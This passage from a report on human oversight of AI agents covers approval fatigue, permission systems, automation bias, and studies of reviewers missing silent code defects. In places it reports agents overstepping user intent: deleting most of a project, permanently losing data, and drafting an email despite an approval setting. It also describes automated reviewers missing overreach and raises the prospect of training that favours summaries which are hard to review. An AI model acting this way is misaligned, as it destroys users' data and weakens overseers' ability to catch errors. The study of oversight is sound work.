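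Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible second loop, through training. If developers count approvals as successes, and tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that write confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make careful review harder. This could happen without any developer intending it, though Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened.

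A similar problem affects software that learns a user's permissions from past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the software to give the same answer in future.

No study appears to have followed reviewers for months to see whether those with less context stop checking sooner. The evidence covers only parts of the argument and often groups three causes together as "approval fatigue". All three lead reviewers to approve quickly, but they change different parts of the formula and need different remedies.

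| Cause | Effect on the formula | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| **Too many prompts** | Attention fades, so each check catches less | Asking less often |
| **Too little information in each prompt** | A check takes longer and catches less | Showing what the action would change |
| **Trust earned by past success** | The reviewer believes that errors are rarer | Pointing out when an action differs from earlier ones |

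### Too many prompts

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests. Another felt that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

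Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is consistent with fatigue, but the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose in the test environment, so under the formula they had little reason to read. And Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer.

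If the number of prompts were the whole problem, people who see fewer prompts should refuse more bad actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three designs on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

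One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Every action approved by hand | Automated review first | User's own rules |
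|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of people** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Average number of prompts** | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| **Unrequested actions blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| **Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked** | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to more refusals. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules decided little in advance. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group.

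However, 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so Yan's experiment is weak evidence about how people behave at the end of a long working day. The result for the rules group is also less certain than the others, because Yan extended recruitment for that group without random assignment and its members saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask". Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but might well have appreciated.

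### Too little information in each prompt

Even when prompts are rare, they can give the reviewer almost no information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Reading the command more carefully would not help, because the prompt does not show which files the script will change.

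The researchers collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

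User review was a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had been uninformative; some reports fall in both groups. A report could have several causes, and the model's errors contributed to 168.

These numbers aren't failure rates, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a report. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe weaknesses, not all of them demonstrated. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost draft, and a user who approved a command without understanding it may blame the agent and never mention the approval prompt.

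The 80 auto-approved cases do not show that automatic approval is riskier, either. They make up 28% of the reports, while Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If other products are similar, about a quarter of the reports would involve automatic approval even if it added no risk. But the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period, so this comparison is inconclusive.

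The reports are more useful for showing how serious the losses can be. At least some data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases of harm or demonstrated weakness where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible.

People do push back when they can judge what they are asked to approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in ordinary language, whereas a permission request usually shows a command. This fits the idea that information matters, but plans also come up less often, and a user may reject one because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

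### Trust earned by past success

An agent that has worked well for weeks gives its user a real reason to check less. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

Usage data from Anthropic show a similar change. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic cautions that the product asks about every action by default, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

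Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers the same study. Some of them may now watch for signs of trouble instead of approving each step. That is still oversight, but it works only while they are watching and only for problems they can see.

Trust becomes a problem when it extends to a different kind of action from the one that earned it. Suppose the agent in the disk-space case has cleared temporary files correctly many times. That is good evidence that it handles temporary files well, but little evidence that it can tell which of a user's archives matter. If the user trusts it with archives anyway and no longer reads the details of each command, adding more details would not correct the mistake.

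### Turning the prompts off

Many users respond by removing prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users also write standing rules that let certain commands through, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

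A standing permission saves time on later requests, but the user grants it after seeing only one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products, and points out that each "always allow" expands what the agent may do, and nothing narrows it again when the task changes. In one of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

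Permissions can be hard to take back. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial agents generally did better, but in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke a session's existing access to a folder.

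Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely inspect or control. In one case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval". The researchers tested the products themselves and could not see their internal workings, so their review describes the choices available in mid-2026 but not how ordinary users respond to them.

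Automated reviewers can lack context too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested one on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a general request to tidy up some work does not authorise overwriting its history.

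A sandbox avoids many prompts by limiting the files and services the agent can reach, but it often blocks legitimate work too. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that stopped agents from running tests or building software. The product then offers to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users switch the sandbox off. Even when it is on, the agent can delete any file inside it. In the disk-space task, the agent needs access to the archive to search it for tax records, and a sandbox that gave it this access would also let it delete the archive.

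Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets an agent make most changes without prompting the user, but holds those changes back until the user has reviewed the result. It still prompts the user before sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo that. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. However, the user gets one long review instead of many short prompts, and can skip that too. Deleted files also keep taking up disk space until the user accepts the deletion, like files in a recycle bin.

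### When approving almost everything is right

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August it reported 97%, which it takes as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate alone can't show that people have stopped looking. If 20 of 1,000 requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of the requests, and someone who approves everything unread has a rate of 100%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses more requests than the perfect one, but may be refusing good requests and approving wrong ones. It matters which requests people refuse, and the overall rate doesn't show that.

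Approving a small change without reading it may be the right decision if anyone can reverse it, and the mistake was asking for approval. Claude Code's automated mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without any review, because developers can inspect and undo those edits later. Anthropic argues that the added safety of manual approval isn't worth the effort for some tasks, but says its automated reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

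This defence of quick approval works only if people slow down for the exceptions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider system privileges. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

People find it harder to slow down for an exception when it looks like the requests before it. Suppose the agent in the disk-space case had asked separately about each of 20 batches of temporary files. The user could have approved all 20 without reading and lost nothing. The next prompt, for the archive, would have the same layout and button, and its command would differ only in the folder's name.

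## Do people catch the errors of automated systems?

A reviewer who reads every request can still approve a bad one. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how people miss errors made by automated systems, using systems that mostly advise people, such as cockpit monitors and software that reads medical scans. In many experiments, people had everything they needed to spot the system's errors and still missed a large share of them.

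The usual explanation is automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, used the term for errors people make when they rely on automated cues as a shortcut, in place of carefully looking for information and thinking it through. It has two forms:

- **Commission errors:** the person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.
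- **Omission errors:** the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

In the disk-space case, suppose the agent recommends deleting the archive because nobody uses it. The reviewer makes a commission error if they approve the deletion even though the same report mentions the tax records. If the report leaves out that the agent could not sign in to the online backup, and the reviewer misses this because they never look at the trace, the reviewer makes an omission error.

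People also overlook things when no machine is involved. To show that automation causes people to miss errors, an experiment has to compare people who have the system with people who do the same task without it.

### Errors in simulated cockpits

Skitka made this comparison with 80 students in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and watched gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had an automated aid that announced events and the button to press for each. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

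Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Even so, students who had the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because the aid helped with the many events it handled correctly. Whether it is worth using depends on how serious the missed events are.

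On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Their doubts about the aid were not enough to make them check. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, though this is only a correlation.

The participants had followed each session from the beginning, so none of them had to start without context. The correct reading was on the same screen as the wrong instruction. To see it, they had to look away from the joystick task, much as a person has to interrupt their own work to check an agent's request. But they could check it with a glance, whereas the reviewer of the archive deletion may have to search 140 steps.

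In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to do, so a second person with nothing else to do might still help. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no measurable effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

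Professional pilots make these errors too. In one simulation, every pilot who received a false automated alert followed it and shut down an engine. Yet in an interview, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine's power to idle, not by shutting it down. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people say they look closely at an agent's riskier requests.

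Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors. People may not look for other information before they act, or they may notice it but give it less weight than the automated advice. Other researchers have added a third, that people look at the contradicting information without taking it in. An approval prompt that shows the contrary evidence beside the request might help with the first problem, because the person no longer has to find it, but it would probably do less for the other two.

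### Wrong advice in radiology

Radiologists classify mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on a scale called BI-RADS, partly by how suspicious they look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and between 20% and 46% of the time when it was wrong, depending on their experience.

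These percentages come from different mammograms, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. The product's first ten answers were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 30% of its later answers were wrong.

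A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested how a commercial AI system affected ten readers from the British breast screening programme. They read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The cases deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

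This was an omission error by skilled people who had found many of the same cancers six weeks earlier. Eye tracking recorded 0.47 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second without AI and 0.44 with it, a fall of about 6%, which seems small next to the fall in detection. People may have still looked at the image but taken the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong.

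Readers correctly cleared more cancer-free cases with AI than without it, even when the system had wrongly marked something suspicious. The test included 14 such cases, of which readers cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with it. The system had marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Perhaps the low scores reassured the readers, although the study can't confirm this.

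The researchers call this a pilot study. All ten readers worked without AI first, so the order may have affected the results, and cancers missed by AI were far more common in the test than in ordinary screening. The study is better evidence that a missing warning can mislead experienced readers than of how many cancers they miss at work.

In both experiments, the evidence was in the images the readers examined. Someone reviewing an agent's action often has to judge it from the agent's own description, as if a radiologist had to check an AI's verdict using the AI's summary of the scan.

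### Does expertise protect people?

Experience helped in some experiments, mostly when the advice was wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check scans of blood vessels in the brain for aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans twice, once with commercial AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there.

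The table shows results by level of experience. For Dratsch and colleagues, the figures are the share of mammograms rated correctly. For Kim and colleagues, they are how often radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm where the software had wrongly marked one.

| Experience | Dratsch: advice correct | Dratsch: advice wrong | Kim: without AI | Kim: with false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
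| **Least** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| **Moderate** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| **Most** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The most experienced radiologists in Kim's study did not become less certain, but there were only three of them. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The tasks differ, and a specialist may find it easier to reject a marked blood vessel than to choose an exact category.

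The least experienced radiologists also had the most to gain from the software. They found all the aneurysms with it, compared with 69% without it. They also wrongly reported aneurysms somewhat more often with it, but the increase was not statistically significant. A hospital might reasonably accept some extra false alarms to find aneurysms that would otherwise be missed.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, also found that wrong advice harmed less experienced participants more. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. These losses are much smaller than the gaps in Dratsch's study. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

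Experience seems to protect people less against omissions. The readers in Taib's study had a median of 14 years' experience, and there is some evidence that experienced pilots are more likely than others to miss problems the automation does not announce. Expertise helps people judge what they have been told to look at, but to catch an omission they first have to decide to look. Many of Kim's radiologists assumed the software was designed to miss very little and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. The study didn't test whether they were right to be unconcerned.

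Kim's radiologists had plenty of information to apply their expertise to. They had the full series of images and could reconstruct them from other angles, though they learned the patient's age only if they asked. An expert programmer who receives only an agent's command has the skill to judge it but may lack the facts, and none of these experiments tested how much skill helps in that situation.

### When people and AI do better together

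Experiments with planted errors show how people respond when a system is wrong, but not whether involving a person improves decisions overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed.

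On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). A company can therefore show that its product helps its users even if the AI would have done better without them.

The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier paper that used the same procedure for several tasks:

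| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds in photographs** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In 100 hotel reviews, the AI would make 27 mistakes. People corrected some of these but also replaced some of its right answers with wrong ones, and ended up with 31 mistakes. In 100 bird photographs, the AI would also make 27 mistakes, but people's final decisions contained only 10, so they must have corrected at least 17. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

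Combinations also did worse when people chose from a fixed set of options (g −0.27) than when they created something such as a text or an image (g 0.19). This difference was statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results. Answering an approval prompt means choosing between fixed options, the kind of task where combinations did worse, while rewriting an agent's draft is closer to creating something.

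Neither the AI's explanations nor its stated confidence made a significant difference on average. But the results varied widely between experiments, so some explanations may help in some tasks.

Average accuracy can be the wrong measure of oversight because it counts all errors equally. Suppose a reviewer wrongly refuses ten harmless deletions but stops one that would have destroyed the only copy of the tax records. The reviewer has made nine more mistakes than an agent acting alone, but most users would be glad of the review. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that including people in radiology and bail decisions may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, though their analysis can't show how often people do so.

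The analysis also provides little evidence about reviewers who lack context. Each experiment had to test people working alone, so people could do the tasks from the material provided. Someone who sees only a command to delete an archive can't do the agent's task from that. The analysis excludes tasks that either the person or the AI can't do alone, including those where the AI lacks something essential that the person knows, such as which records the user wants to keep.

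AI systems have improved greatly since June 2023. If the pattern holds, a person's involvement now lowers average accuracy in more tasks. This is an inference, since the pattern comes from comparing different experiments and newer systems may work with people in different ways. Later radiology experiments don't settle the question. Kim and colleagues found that AI raised the share of aneurysms found from 88% to 97% without reducing accuracy on healthy patients, which fits the finding that AI helps people. But researchers chose the cases partly by whether the AI had been right, so its score on them does not show how well it would do alone in practice.

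### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws and policies let public bodies use algorithms, for example to assess benefit claims or the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as a person oversees the decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require a person's involvement to be "meaningful".

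Green argues that the policies requiring human oversight all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they mostly can't. The policies may then do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

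Green instead proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that oversight is for more than catching errors. Someone refused a benefit may know that their file contains another person's income. An official who can hear this and reverse the decision is valuable even if they would never have noticed the mistake themselves. European data protection law recognises this purpose. Where it permits certain fully automated decisions, it generally gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. This argument supports human review of appeals better than it supports routine human approval, because nobody outside the office sees most decisions before they take effect.

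Somebody has to be responsible for the decision, but that doesn't mean it should be the person who clicks "approve". An official who has two minutes and no access to the reasons behind a score can't do much to prevent an error, and blaming them doesn't fix the cause. Responsibility can even make people defer more to the system. Two of the radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm marked by the AI, even if they doubted it was there, because of the possible legal consequences.

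A third objection is that people may oversee badly because they have too many cases, too little information or no real authority to disagree. The experiments support this only in part. Skitka's students were busy with the joystick and might have done better without that distraction. But the screening readers in Taib's study were doing their own professional task with the images in front of them, and they still missed more of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it than when they worked without it. Better conditions may reduce such errors, but good information and relevant skill did not prevent them.

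Green's conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad if it covers every task, since people corrected most of the AI's mistakes in identifying birds. The proposal to require evidence doesn't depend on that conclusion. An agency that expects its officials to do as well as the people who identified birds could test them on real cases with known errors before relying on their oversight.

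### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used for hiring or for judging whether someone can get credit, and some systems in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that tidies files on a private computer would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 of the Act is mainly about how providers design the system. They must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

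- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

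These duties answer part of Green's criticism, because a person who signs off the output without understanding it would not meet them. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could explain automation bias in the training material, and overseers could be fully aware of it and still miss errors. When Skitka described both kinds of error to students in advance, they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events.

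The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they shared a screen and could leave the checking to each other. Two people who check separately may do better, though the same match could still mislead both.

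Article 14 also does not say how much of a system's earlier work the overseer must see. A provider might argue that the overseer can interpret a clear final output without seeing that work. But if an agent has worked for hours, a requirement to monitor it for anomalies would be hard to meet without some record of what it did. It is not yet clear how regulators will interpret this.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

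## Do people who supervise AI agents catch their errors?

People who supervise AI agents miss many of the errors that no test or warning reveals, and they are often confident the work is right. Few experiments have measured this. In the most detailed one, programmers resolved 39% of such errors overall, but the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

### Code that passes its checks and is still wrong

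Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent that wrote directly into their file. The researchers controlled which kind of code each participant got:

- **Correct code** met all the requirements.
- **Code with a silent defect** broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks that came with the task.
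- **Visibly failing code** failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Each person did two rounds of three tasks, one of each kind per round, and saw their results after the first round. Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Practice, the feedback or both could explain the improvement, because every participant had both. The feedback showed people that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, and one participant said it "made me think there might be a trap". The first-round figure is probably closer to how people review when nobody has warned them.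 However, another participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious.

The table shows the six silent defects, with both rounds combined.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Merge overlapping class times** | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| **List who attended each class** | Left people out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
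| **Report each machine's current status** | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| **Order a waiting list** | Used the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| **Merge duplicate tags** | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| **Add up members' charges** | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

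Each percentage is rough because each task had only about 12 attempts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 1 in 12 versus 9 in 12. The researchers who planted the defects had not seen these differences in their pilot, so they didn't know which defects would be hard to find.

Python beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest.

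These participants had all asked for the code minutes earlier and could open the requirements with one click. The experiment therefore shows how often people miss errors when they have the context, but not how much worse they would do without it.

### Checking without finding anything

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people often treat as one:

- **Perceived oversight** is how confident people are in the result and how thoroughly they believe they checked it.
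- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly do to check, such as running the code or asking the agent about it.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix the defect.

A company's records usually show only that someone opened the file, ran the tests and pressed "approve". In this experiment, most people who missed a defect had taken steps like these. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants made at least one check beyond the required one.

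The researchers traced where the checking failed in the 43 tasks that ended with the defect still in place. The right-hand column gives an invented equivalent from the disk-space case.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Equivalent in the disk-space case |
|---|---|---|
| **Relied on the required checks alone** | 6 | Sees that the command is valid and approves it |
| **Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example** | 23 | Asks the agent whether it is sure |
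| **Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered** | 5 | Checks whether any program still uses the folder |
| **Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it** | 5 | Reads that the agent could not sign in to the online backup, and moves on |
| **Recognised the defect but did not fix it** | 4 | Tries to protect the tax records, but protects the wrong subfolder |

General checks account for more than half of the failures. In the task about charges, a participant could rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its code without learning anything about refunds. Even a sensible test of a cancelled charge would have shown no problem. But someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen at once that the total was not zero.

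Participants made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of tasks), but recognised the defect in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second. They seem to have chosen better checks and read the results more carefully in the second round.

This analysis depends on visible actions, and someone who reads the code and thinks about it may take few of them. People who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. A manager who judged reviewers by their activity could easily rate the better ones lower.

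### Why confidence is a poor guide

Participants missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. These differences are too small to distinguish good reviews from bad ones by the reviewer's confidence, which barely fell after participants saw their first results.

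Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only for comparing a person with themselves. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they resolved. Across people, higher ratings did not go with more checking. A reviewer's report of checking less than usual may therefore be a useful warning, but a claim of thorough checking means little if the reviewer's habits are unknown. People gave these ratings after finishing each task, so some may have felt thorough because they had found something.

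Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on those in which they missed it (5.8 minutes). Part of the difference is the time it took to repair the code. A long review does not guarantee success, because participants spent longer on the class times (8.7 minutes), where only one of twelve succeeded, than on the charges (6.1 minutes), where nine did.

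*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy among 86 Python programmers. They judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. Each programmer saw ten assertions, half of them wrong, together with the function they described. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

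The programmers accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions, about as many as if they had tossed a coin. They did better than chance overall because they accepted 74% of the correct ones. They could partly tell the two apart, but when in doubt they leaned towards accepting.

Some of the assertions came with a plain-language explanation. On the whole, these explanations did not make people more accurate, and poor ones led to worse judgements than good ones. Poor explanations also raised average confidence from 3.99, with no explanation, to 4.25. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and newer models may explain code better. But if their explanations are mostly right, people will have less reason to doubt the few that are wrong.

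### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. The researchers then looked for the same effect in their experiment. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

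A single success may therefore be enough to make people relax again. If so, any extra care would soon end, because a good agent succeeds most of the time.

The evidence for this is thin, since the 11 tasks came from only six people. The figures also don't quite fit the explanation. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. If a failure made people careful and the effect then wore off, detection should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Something else, such as chance or harder tasks, probably lowered the figure, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They call the result suggestive.

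### How developers say they oversee agents

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 described four kinds of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts. They first set limits, for example by listing what the agent may never delete. They then plan the task with the agent and split it into small pieces, partly because small changes are easier to review. They seldom watch the agent work, though an unusually long run may make them look. Afterwards they review the finished code.

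That last step is tiring. When a developer finds a mistake and asks the agent to fix it, the agent may change other parts of the code too, so the developer has to review everything again. Many use rules of thumb to get through the work:

- **If the plan was good, the work is good.** One developer looked at the plan and the result, and did not care what the agent did in between.
- **If the tests pass, the code is right.** Test results are much quicker to read than code.
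- **A quick look will reveal any serious problem.** One developer ran an eye over the names and inputs of new functions and asked about any that seemed out of place.
- **On unfamiliar ground, trust the agent.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But the silent-defect experiment shows that reviewers who follow them can miss errors. Every silent defect was designed to pass its tests, and the participants who knew the least Python, and so had the most reason to trust the agent, resolved the fewest defects.

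One developer gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when they agreed. This would catch slips that only one of them makes, but it helps less when both lack the same fact. In the disk-space case, two agents could look at the same old file dates and both conclude that nobody needs the archive.

Developers did not apply the rules everywhere. One read and approved every line of code that colleagues depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. The researchers asked people what they do but did not test them, so the interviews can't show how many errors either approach lets through. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks.

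### When the amount of code doubles

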